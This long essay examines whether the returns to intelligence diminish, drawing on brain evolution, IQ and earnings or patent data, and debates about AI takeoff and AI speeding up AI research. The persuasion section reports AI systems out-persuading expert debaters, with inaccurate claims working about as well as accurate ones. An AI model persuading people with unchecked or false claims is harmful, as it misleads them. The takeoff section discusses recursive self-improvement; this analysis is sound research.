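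Piantadosi and Kidd tested the theory by comparing groups of primate species. Groups that wean their young later did better on tests of intelligence, even after allowing for brain size. *The degree of altriciality and performance in a cognitive task* reports a similar link between helpless young and cognitive performance among warm-blooded animals. These correlations fit the theory, but they would also arise if clever species wean late because their young have more to learn.

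### Running out of knowledge or time

In the cultural brain hypothesis, brain capacity beyond what the available knowledge can fill still needs food but brings no benefit. Brains should therefore stop growing when the benefit of extra capacity falls, and start growing again if the group accumulates more to learn. This would help to explain why brain growth resumed after long pauses. The shrinkage of brains since the ice ages is as hard to reconcile with this hypothesis as with Cannell's argument about experience, unless people began to specialise and each needed a smaller part of the group's knowledge.

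Isler and van Schaik, who calculated a limit of 600–700 millilitres for a hominin living like an ape, explain brain size by how much energy mothers can spare. In their "expensive brain" framework, a species can feed a larger brain by getting more energy or by using less for something else, often growth and reproduction. In the second case, brain size stops increasing when births no longer replace deaths. *Why big brains?*, a comparison of primates and carnivores, likewise suggests that life-history traits such as the length of pregnancy may limit which species can evolve large brains.

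The limit depends heavily on how many of the young survive. Suppose a mother has 16.5 years to bear children. If she gives birth every five and a half years, as chimpanzees do, she has three children, and two-thirds of them must survive to replace her and the father. If she gives birth every three years, she has an average of 5.5, and only 36% need to survive. A species that loses half its young would therefore die out with births every five and a half years but grow with births every three.

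### Mortality as a cost of learning

High mortality also makes learning less worthwhile. The loss is exponential, as in Shulman's example of the short-lived small animal, because the same fraction of the surviving animals dies in each extra month of learning. If 5% of the survivors die each year, 46% live to benefit from 15 years of learning.

A small model shows how this interacts with the returns to learning. Suppose that an animal learns for t years before it can use its skill, that its skill grows in proportion to t^b, and that it dies at a constant rate m. Its expected payoff is then proportional to:

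t^b × e^(−mt)

This is highest when t = b ÷ m. The best amount of time to spend learning is therefore longer when returns diminish weakly (a high b) and when deaths are rare (a low m). In the table, doubling the time spent learning raises skill by 41% when b = 0.5 and by 15% when b = 0.2.

| Death rate | Best learning time, weaker diminishing returns | Best learning time, stronger diminishing returns |
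|---|---|---|
| Half die every three months | 2 months | 4 weeks |
| 20% die each year | 2.2 years | 11 months |
| 5% die each year | 10 years | 4 years |
| 2.5% die each year | 20 years | 8 years |

A brain that takes ten years to train is worth growing only in the bottom half of the table, mainly when returns diminish weakly. Culture alone would not have been enough for a short-lived animal, and an animal with little to learn would have benefited less from a long life. *The degree of altriciality and performance in a cognitive task* cites a model by Ghirlanda and collaborators in which animals similarly need enough time to learn before they can behave intelligently.

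If skill also prevents deaths, skill and survival can reinforce each other. People who can make fire and weapons lose fewer children to predators, which makes it worthwhile to spend longer learning. The brain model leaves this out because its death rate is fixed. González-Forero and colleagues warn that letting mortality depend on skill could change their results qualitatively.

This loop weakens as fewer deaths remain that skill can prevent. Foragers could do little about the infectious diseases that Shulman emphasised, however clever they were. Suppose that 5% of a population died each year and that infections caused four-fifths of those deaths. Skill that prevented all the remaining deaths would reduce the death rate only to 4% and lengthen the best learning time by a quarter. Medicine has since prevented most deaths from infection in rich countries, but only in the past few generations,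 which is far too recent for brain size to have responded.

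## What more intelligence yields in technological societies

In the brain model, a perfect forager gets only about 10% more food than an ordinary adult, because the formula caps how much food skill can bring in. Societies with science and markets have no obvious cap of this kind, and one person's idea can reach millions of customers. These societies keep records of what people earn, invent and publish, so researchers can check whether the rewards of extra ability shrink towards the top of the human range.

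### What a standard deviation earns

In 2015 the economist Eric Hanushek and three co-authors compared the wages and numeracy scores of adults in 22 countries. Among mid-career workers, those who scored one standard deviation higher in numeracy earned 18% more on average. The difference was 12–15% in the Nordic countries and 28% in the United States. Numerate people also tend to come from better-off families, so extra numeracy alone would probably raise wages by less.

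These figures suggest that Shulman's "one or two percent" meant the gain per IQ point. An 18% gain per SD is about 1.1% per point, and 28% is about 1.7%, so his estimate is about right per point and far too low per SD. But on that reading, the arithmetic no longer supports his conclusion. A doubled brain that added two SD of ability would raise income by 39% at the average rate, about twice the 20% needed to feed it. Because modern salaries suggest a larger payoff, the case for a modest one among our ancestors has to rest on evidence about their children.

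The premium also grows with age. In *Cognitive Performance and Labor Market Outcomes*, Lin, Lutter and Ruhm (2016) followed Americans who took a military aptitude test at 16 to 23, and found that high scorers pulled further ahead as they got older. They earned more per hour and worked more hours. Employers may take years to discover who is good at a job, and able people may learn more from each year of work. Studies that stop at age 30 therefore underestimate the premium.

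Test scores predict wealth less well than they predict income. Scientific American's *A Wealth of Smarts Does Not Guarantee Actual Wealth* describes a study of more than 7,000 Americans in which higher scorers had higher incomes but no more wealth. *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability* (Gladstone and Barrett, 2023) reports a correlation of only 0.13 between ability at age 10 and savings at 46 in British data.

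### How clever the highest earners are

A Swedish study seems to show that ability stops mattering near the top of the pay scale. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the conscription test scores of about 59,000 men with their later wages. Average scores rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them, although they earned twice as much as the next 2% (Linköping University, 2023). The researchers think luck and social background probably explain much of the difference in pay (University of Amsterdam, 2023).

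The study measures how clever high earners are, which doesn't show how much clever people earn. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 men, the ten cleverest all earn twice the average, and ninety men of ordinary ability earn just as much through luck or a family firm. The typical high earner is then no cleverer than his neighbours, even though being one of the ten cleverest doubles a man's income.

The plateau is also absent in neighbouring Finland and Norway. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) repeated the comparison with Finnish conscripts and found that average scores kept rising all the way to the top 1% of earners. Earnings also rose with scores at every level of ability. Terviö, Bratsberg and Rogeberg then added Norway, using data on more than 350,000 men from each country. They found the steepest rise at the very top in both countries, according to Marginal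 Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). Some high scorers earned very little, but almost none of the top earners had very low scores.

The steepening is less remarkable than it sounds, because percentiles squeeze the top of a distribution together. The step from the 90th percentile to the top 1% covers much more ground than the step from the 80th to the 90th. One can work out what a steady link would look like, with a correlation of 0.42 between ability and earnings throughout:

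| Men's position in earnings | Average position in test scores, if the link is steady | Average position in Finland |
|---|---|---|
| 80th percentile | 60th percentile | 60th percentile |
| 90th percentile | 65th percentile | 68th percentile |
| Top 1% | 80th percentile | 80th percentile |

The Finnish results near the top are roughly what a steady link between ability and pay would predict. They are evidence against diminishing returns, but they do not show that ability suddenly matters more among the best paid.

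Nobody has explained why Sweden differs. Terviö suggests that the two countries' data may separate earnings from capital income differently, which would matter most among top earners, or that some future high earners in Sweden didn't try hard on the test. Sweden's coarse nine-point scale probably isn't the reason, since Terviö got nearly the same curve from a nine-point scale as from detailed scores.

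In all three countries, the top 1% of earners are, on average, only about one SD cleverer than the typical man, an IQ of roughly 115. Pay at that level also depends heavily on the industry. *Since You're So Rich, You Must* reports that average earnings in finance, in both Sweden and the United States, rose from 110% of the private-sector average in the mid-1980s to 170% in 2014, which is too fast to be plausibly explained by bankers becoming cleverer.

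### Whether a plateau would be visible

Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, found no threshold beyond which higher intelligence scores stopped helping, although many people believe there is one at an IQ of about 120. They used data on 48,558 people from four long-running American and British studies. They fitted both straight lines and curves to the relationship between ability in youth and a wide range of outcomes in work, education, health and social life. The straight lines explained between 0.2% and 25.6% of the variation in outcomes, and the curves explained only another 0.1% on average.

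But a bend near the top affects few people, so it adds little to the explained variation even when it matters a great deal to them. Czerwiński, Konarski and Atroszko (2025), in *Lack of measurement invariance in mental health assessment across intelligence levels*, make this criticism, and point out that Brown and colleagues treated anything under 1% as negligible. The size of the problem is easy to calculate. Suppose that ability explains 16% of the variation in some outcome, and that its benefit stops completely at a certain score:

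| Benefit stops at | People above that score | Extra variation explained by letting the line bend |
|---|---|---|
| IQ 100 | 50% | 4.3% |
| IQ 120 | 9% | 0.5% |
| IQ 130 | 2.3% | 0.09% |
| IQ 145 | 0.13% | 0.003% |

A complete plateau at an IQ of 130 would add less than a tenth of what Brown and colleagues counted as meaningful. Their results are good evidence against a plateau at 100 and fair evidence against one at 120. They provide little evidence about 130 or above, where only about 1,100 of the participants should have scored.

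The same studies don't settle Friedman's suggestion that the genes behind genius might also make minds less reliable. Brown and colleagues found no drawback to high ability. Czerwiński and colleagues cite several large studies in which mental health got worse again at the highest scores, but their own analysis suggests that common questionnaires don't measure the same thing in people of different ability.

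### Patents and papers within the top 1%

To learn what more intelligence yields above an IQ of 130, researchers have to seek out people who score that high. The psychologist Julian Stanley did this in 1971, when he began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth. He and his successors gave the SAT, an American university entrance test, to gifted children of about 12 or 13. Wai, Brown and Chabris (2018) consider the SAT a reasonably good proxy for general ability in *Using Standardized Test Scores to Include General Cognitive Ability in Education Research*. The test is difficult enough for children of that age to distinguish the exceptional from the very able.

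In 2010 a team led by Kimberley Robertson reported on more than 2,000 participants about 25 years after they took the test. All had scored in the top 1%. The team divided them into quarters by score and compared the top quarter with the bottom one. The top quarter had roughly:

- five times the odds of having published research in science, technology, engineering or mathematics
- three and a half times the odds of holding a doctorate
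- three times the odds of holding a patent
- a little over twice the odds of an income in the top 5%.

If the participants were spread like the top 1% of the whole population, the average IQ would be about 136 in the bottom quarter and 147 in the top quarter. An 11-point difference, entirely above the supposed threshold of 130, would then correspond to three times as many patents. The real difference was probably larger, because later rounds of recruitment had a higher cutoff. Even if it was 20 points, such an increase in patents would be strong evidence against a plateau at that threshold.

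The study has its own weaknesses. Children who do very well on a university test at 12 may be unusually keen on mathematics as well as unusually able, and talent programmes may have given the highest scorers extra opportunities. Patents vary enormously in value, so three times as many patent holders need not mean three times as much useful invention.

Data on Finnish conscripts allow a check in the general population. Terviö reports that Philippe Aghion and three co-authors linked the military test scores to patent records. The share of men who became inventors rose steadily with ability, from under 1% among those below the median on the visual reasoning test to about 7% among those with the highest score. If the highest scorers were about two SD above average, they were 2.8 SD above the typical man in the lower half, so a sevenfold difference means that the chance of becoming an inventor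 roughly doubles with each SD.

Psychologists can miss returns like these when they study only people who have already succeeded. Suppose that ability has a correlation of 0.5 with scientific achievement in the whole population, and so explains 25% of the variation. Among people in the top 1% of ability, the correlation falls to 0.18 and ability explains only 3%. Each extra point of ability adds as much to achievement as before, but everyone in the group has nearly the same score, so luck, effort and personality account for most of the remaining differences. This effect, called range restriction, makes ability look unimportant among physicists, just as it makes height look unimportant among professional basketball players.

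Averages can also mislead when a few people produce most of the value. Suppose that one in a thousand people with an IQ of 145 or more makes a discovery worth a billion dollars, and the rest do ordinary professional work. The discoveries add an average of a million dollars per person in this group. But a survey of 10,000 people from the general population would include only 13 or 14 people in the group. There is a 99% chance that none of them would have made such a discovery, and the survey would then miss the added value entirely.

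### Chollet on genius and circumstance

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that very high intelligence rarely brings extraordinary achievement. Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely* (2018) quotes the passage. Chollet accepts that someone with an IQ of 130 is far more likely to succeed than someone with an IQ of 70, but sees no evidence that 170 is better than 130. Richard Feynman reported a score of 126 and James Watson 124, scores that many mediocre scientists share. Chollet asks how many of the roughly 50,000 people alive with IQs of 170 or more will solve a problem a tenth as significant as Watson's.

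Chollet argues that people think with the help of their civilisation. A gifted child born 10,000 years ago would have learned one language of perhaps 5,000 words, never learned to read, and met few problems that needed a gifted mind. He concludes that our environment, not our brain, is now the bottleneck.

The data on patents and publications contradict the claim about scores above 130, at least up to about 150. They can't settle it for 170, because ordinary tests don't measure reliably that high and very few people would score there. On a scale with a standard deviation of 15, only about 12,000 of the world's eight billion people should reach 170, and most of them have probably never taken a proper test.

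Famous scientists with modest scores prove little, because so many more people have modest scores than very high ones. About 6.8% of people have IQs between 120 and 130, and 0.04% have IQs above 150, a ratio of about 160 to one. Even if each person in the higher group were 100 times as likely to make a great discovery, most of the discoveries from these two groups would come from the lower one.

In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky argues that brains are a bottleneck in AI research. If they were not, making researchers think 1,000 times faster would not speed up the research at all. He would expect progress perhaps 50 times as fast, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments. The 50 is only a guess, but the claim that there would be no speedup seems hard to defend. Yudkowsky also mentions a game in which Garry Kasparov beat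 thousands of chess players who chose their moves together online. Both sides had the same board and rules, so circumstances can't explain the result, though an internet forum is a clumsy way to combine minds.

Chollet is right that the value of an ability depends on circumstances. The ability to improve transistors would have had no use in the Pleistocene. Today, the earnings premium for an extra standard deviation of numeracy is about twice as large in the United States as in the Nordic countries. Hermo, Päällysaho and colleagues (2022) found that logical reasoning became more valuable relative to vocabulary in the Swedish labour market. They estimate that this change explains 37% of a rise in reasoning scores, as parents and schools put more emphasis on reasoning.

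But none of this makes extra ability worthless. The evidence suggests that ability and circumstances multiply each other's effects, so an improvement in either helps more when the other is better. If circumstances were instead a bottleneck for modern scientists, as hot dogs were in the earlier example where free buns hardly helped, those with higher scores would publish no more than the rest.

Chollet has since written a post comparing raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, which Towell quotes and disputes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. A ball can be only so round, and once it is nearly perfect, further improvement hardly matters. If human minds were close to such a limit, the benefits of more intelligence should be levelling off among the most able people. They don't seem to be, though the limit could lie beyond the level of those people.

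### What others gain

Earnings measure the private return on ability, which goes to the person who has it. The social return also includes what everyone else gains. Aghion and the same co-authors found in 2018 that Finnish inventors received 8% of the income their inventions brought to people in their firms, while business owners and other employees got the rest. Nordhaus estimated that innovators as a whole keep about 2.2% of an innovation's value. If both figures applied to the same invention, the inventor would receive about 0.2% of its value. The two studies define the gains differently, so the true share could easily be several times higher or lower, but it is clearly small.

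This widens the gap between what ability does for a society and what it did for our ancestors' fitness:

| Payoff | Gain per SD of ability |
|---|---|
| Surviving children, ancient West Eurasia | about 1%, if selection favoured ability itself |
| Children, Swedish men of above-average ability | 0–3% |
| Wages, Nordic countries | 12–15% |
| Wages, United States | 28% |
| Chance of becoming an inventor, Finnish men | about 100% |

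The last row counts inventors, not the value of their inventions. Most of that value goes to other people, so the rows above don't include it either. Someone who knew only the figures for children would badly underestimate how much extra ability contributes to technology.

Comparisons between individuals can also exaggerate the social return to intelligence. If the number of research jobs is limited, cleverer applicants partly displace others who would have done the work nearly as well. Raising everyone's ability by one SD would then produce less than twice as many inventions. Wage comparisons have a similar problem, since some of the extra pay comes from beating rivals to a good job.

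Even a much smaller effect on invention would add up. Suppose that an extra SD of intelligence for everyone raised wages by 15% at once, and that the additional inventions raised productivity growth from 1% to 1.5% a year. After 30 years, the faster growth alone would have made people 16% richer, about as much as the immediate gain. After a century, it would have made them 64% richer.

There is no good direct measurement of the social return to compare with these numbers. In *Hive Mind*, the economist Garett Jones looks for it in the average test scores of nations. But rich countries can afford better food, medicine and schools, which all raise test scores, so it is hard to tell how much of the link between scores and wealth comes from ability increasing wealth.

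All of this evidence covers only a few SD within one species. Even the most selective group in the precocious youth study, the top one in 10,000, starts only 3.7 SD above the average. Yudkowsky compares people to cars of the same make and model, with the same engine in slightly different sizes. Someone who had studied only the differences between chimpanzees would have had no reason to expect that a more intelligent species could land on the Moon. Equally, the benefits of intelligence could keep rising up to an IQ of 150 and still level off at 200.

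The IQ scale cannot measure intelligence far beyond that of the people in these studies, because it ranks people against one another. About one person in 10^23 would score 10 SD above average, and only about 10^11 people have ever lived.

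## What the argument implies for AI takeoff

Some AI systems now outperform human experts at tasks such as persuasion, so they can provide evidence from beyond the human range. But a forecast of takeoff also depends on how hard it is to improve AI, which studies of human brains cannot measure.

### From skulls to AI research

Drawing conclusions about AI takeoff from human evolution takes several steps. The first is to estimate, from the fact that brains stopped growing, how much fitness a little more brain tissue would have added. We then have to estimate how much fitness better thinking would have added, how much technology benefits from better thinking, and how much AI research in particular does. Finally, we have to compare the gain in research with the difficulty of improving AI.

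If pelvis width and food supply stopped human intelligence from increasing while it still improved fitness substantially, better thinking was probably still valuable at the human level, and AI engineers face neither limit. That inference fails if extra intelligence would have improved fitness only modestly. Even then, better AI could be very useful unless extra ability contributes about as little to technology as it did to fitness.

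The nearest AI equivalent of diminishing returns to brain size is diminishing returns to running bigger networks on more hardware, so the claim provides little evidence about better algorithms. The view that evolution had not finished, or could not reach better designs, implies that such designs exist. Engineers may find some of them because they can change several parts at once, but we can't infer from this how many years the search would take.

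The last position is that reproductive payoff is the wrong measure, so we can't infer how much intelligence helps technology from how much it helps reproduction. The two do seem to differ, since extra ability brings able Swedish men hardly any more children but greatly raises a Finnish man's chance of becoming an inventor. Christiano rejects the same inference, arguing that evolution was not selecting for technology. If forecasters can't make that inference, they have to study technology directly.

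### The reinvestment condition

AI growth can feed on itself only if each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. Yudkowsky expresses this condition as k above one, borrowing k from nuclear engineering. He quotes a similar condition from the philosopher David Chalmers, that a given increase in a system's intelligence must bring an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

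The condition depends on two numbers. Suppose that AI becomes twice as capable by some measure. Let R be the factor by which this multiplies the amount of research done each month, and D the factor by which the next doubling needs more research than the last one did. The next doubling then takes D ÷ R times as long as the last, and

k = log R ÷ log D

is the number of further doublings that the extra research can support before the pace falls back to its old level. Some invented values show how the two numbers interact:

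| Research done after AI doubles (R) | Research needed for the next doubling (D) | k | Time the next doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 4 | × 8 | 0.67 | 2 times as long |
| × 4 | × 2 | 2.0 | half as long |
| × 1.2 | × 1.5 | 0.45 | 1.25 times as long |
| × 1.2 | × 1.1 | 1.9 | 0.92 times as long |

In the top row, more intelligence is very useful, yet progress slows down because each doubling is so much harder than the one before. In the bottom row, more intelligence is only slightly useful, but progress still speeds up. So even if the physical-limits position were entirely right about the value of more intelligence, AI might not improve explosively.

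Shulman gave Patel an estimate of D based on the history of computer chips. While the computing power a dollar buys rose a million-fold, the workforce needed to keep improving chips rose 18-fold. A million-fold increase is about 20 doublings, so each doubling took roughly 16% more people than the last. If AI did all of this work, doubling the computing power would double the number of AI workers, so R would be 2, k would be about 4.8, and each doubling would take 58% as long as the one before.

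If that pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would take less than two and a half times as long as the first one, so some other limit must take over. Shulman says that other inputs to research would eventually become bottlenecks and that chips are approaching physical limits. The estimate also assumes that AI can replace the whole workforce. If AI does only part of the work, R is smaller.

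Knowing k would not be enough to predict the speed of takeoff, because the speed also depends on how long each round takes. The Chicago pile reached a k of 1.0006 only with the help of neutrons that uranium's fission products released after a delay. Yudkowsky notes that if the pile had reached 1.0006 with the immediate neutrons alone, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes. Shulman makes a similar distinction for AI between better software, which can run immediately on existing chips, and better chip designs, which help only the chips made afterwards.

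### What evolution suggests about the difficulty

Yudkowsky also uses the steady pace of hominin evolution to argue about how hard it is to improve a mind. Natural selection, not the hominins themselves, improved hominin brains. If the minds had been improving themselves, he argues, each gain would have made the next come sooner. He expects a self-improving AI either to stall, because it is too weak to add much to what its designers did, or to start improving rapidly, with only a narrow range in between.

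This gives some reason to doubt that difficulty rises steeply just above the human level. It is weak evidence about D, partly because a change that is hard to produce by mutation may be easy to engineer, or the reverse.

Humans may also have made a gain that can't be repeated. People landed on the Moon and chimpanzees didn't, partly because people can pass on what they learn. If most of the benefit came from going from no accumulated knowledge to some, a smarter species that shared knowledge better might gain much less. Yudkowsky replies that the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing, which would be odd if the important threshold had already been crossed. AI could go further by copying a complete skill from one system to another. He leaves open whether the gain can be repeated, and we can't settle that by comparing chimpanzees with people.

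### Persuasion and forecasting

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that many important tasks leave little room to surpass human ability. They accept that machines are far better than people at chess, where speed counts. But in many other tasks, they argue, chance sets an "irreducible error", and people are already close to it. On this view, the diminishing returns come from the task rather than the brain, since no amount of intelligence helps anyone predict a fair coin.

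In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

The evidence on persuasion goes against the general idea. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped to choose the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The debaters shifted people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. After two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters who returned still trailed by 4.1 points.

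AI's advantage over the debaters at persuading people disappeared when the researchers limited it to their message length and writing speed. Normally, AI replied with 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. The limits cut the checkable claims AI made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Its advantage seems to have come from how much it could say, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

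AI also beat professional fundraisers. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. This still doesn't test the exact prediction, because giving away part of a pound is hardly against a person's own interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier experiment, in which people gave up a £20 bonus, arguing that people often donate willingly.

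Most of the effect also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

The forecasting claim is harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that it is unclear how much to allow for minor human failings, such as giving probabilities that are consistently too high or too low.

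A tie between AI and a team of trained people would also be ambiguous, because both might have reached the limit set by chance, or AI might be passing the people as it improves. One way to tell is to average the two sides' forecasts. If the average were clearly more accurate than either side's forecasts, both sides would be making avoidable mistakes and neither would be at the limit.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, says the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion have been falsified or soon will be. That conclusion is premature for persuasion, because the essay's exact claim has not been properly tested.

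### AI at work on AI

How far AI can speed up its own improvement depends on what it adds to AI research, and AI companies have begun to publish figures on this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by people in the research organisation. OpenAI did not expect overall progress to speed up that much. Planning made up only a minimal share of the agents' output, and research also needs computing power for experiments.

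The sequel, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), appeared on 18 November and estimates how often agents finish a task without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. It also reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

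This unevenness limits the overall gain. If AI did half of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would go only twice as fast. It would go five times as fast with 80% automated and twenty times as fast with 95%. Most of the possible gain comes from automating the last few tasks, so a small speed-up today is weak evidence against a large one later. But fast progress on the easy tasks doesn't show that the hard ones will follow soon.

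Google's statements about how much AI helps to improve AI seem to conflict. Its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, although AI had taken over some parts of the work. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times on 29 November that AI systems helping to improve themselves were a major factor in the company's recent gains.

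Both could be true. Kavukcuoglu was speaking after four releases in five weeks, and a company can release models faster without improving them faster. AI's help may also have kept progress from slowing. If each improvement needs more research than the last, a growing contribution from AI can leave the pace unchanged, as happens when R equals D and k is one. Google was also adding computing power, so AI's contribution is hard to isolate.

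The largest reported speed-up is at Anthropic, where staff of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, spent eleven weeks between August and October. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

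METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. That would mean progress ran at about twice the old pace with AI's help and would have run at 1.2 times the old pace without it, so AI multiplied the pace by roughly 1.7. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

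Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. But the factor of 1.7 measures only what today's AI adds. For k to exceed one, the next model has to add enough beyond that to outpace the rising difficulty.

A rival explanation for the speed-up is that Anthropic was late to adopt a method its competitors already used. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then, the best score on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. The forum writer nostalgebraist, commenting on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's models sped up in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement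 roughly doubled once and then held steady.

A one-off gain would produce a single bend followed by a straight line, while reinvestment with k above one should bend the line upwards repeatedly. We can't tell which pattern will hold from one bend in each company's record. The index is also an uncertain guide, because ten points may represent more ability at one level than at another. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that the acceleration may be confined to tasks whose answers are easy to check.

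Agents do worse on the messier work inside companies than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts of how long a task AI can complete with an 80% chance of success. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives nearly 27 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times the figure implied by OpenAI's internal data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the figure implied by Google's (about 9 minutes). The comparison somewhat understates what AI can do, since researchers sometimes give it tasks that nobody could complete. It still counts against forecasts that treat benchmark scores as a measure of how much of a researcher's job AI can do.

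### Speed, copies and cost

These results concern the technological return to intelligence and don't show how much greater intelligence helped our ancestors. Skill at debugging software would not have helped a forager find food. Even as measures of the technological return, the results combine the effects of better thinking with those of advantages that no brain could have evolved.

One chip can run AI for all 168 hours of the week, about four times a normal working week. Shulman told Patel in 2023 that factories were making tens of millions of advanced chips a year. If each chip ran AI as capable as one person, ten million of them would do the work of 40 million people without being cleverer than a person. Weaker AI can also make up for some of its mistakes by trying a problem many times and choosing the most common answer.

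This work can be expensive. The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices in August, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest users' bills at $23,000 a day. To find out how much of AI's advantage comes from better thinking, researchers would have to give people and AI the same time and budget. Hackenburg and colleagues did part of this by slowing AI to a debater's pace, which eliminated its advantage over the coached debaters.

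Takeoff forecasters have less need to separate these advantages, because R includes all research, whether it comes from better ideas or from more copies working faster. Takeoff could therefore be fast even if minds far above the human level were only slightly more useful than ours. If they were much more useful, the time needed for experiments or a shortage of computing power could still make takeoff slow.

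Narayanan and Kapoor add that people have to find uses for each advance and adopt them, which took decades with electricity and computers. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. Such limits could delay AI's effects on the economy for years. AI itself could still improve quickly during that time, because a laboratory can use a better research agent the day it is ready.
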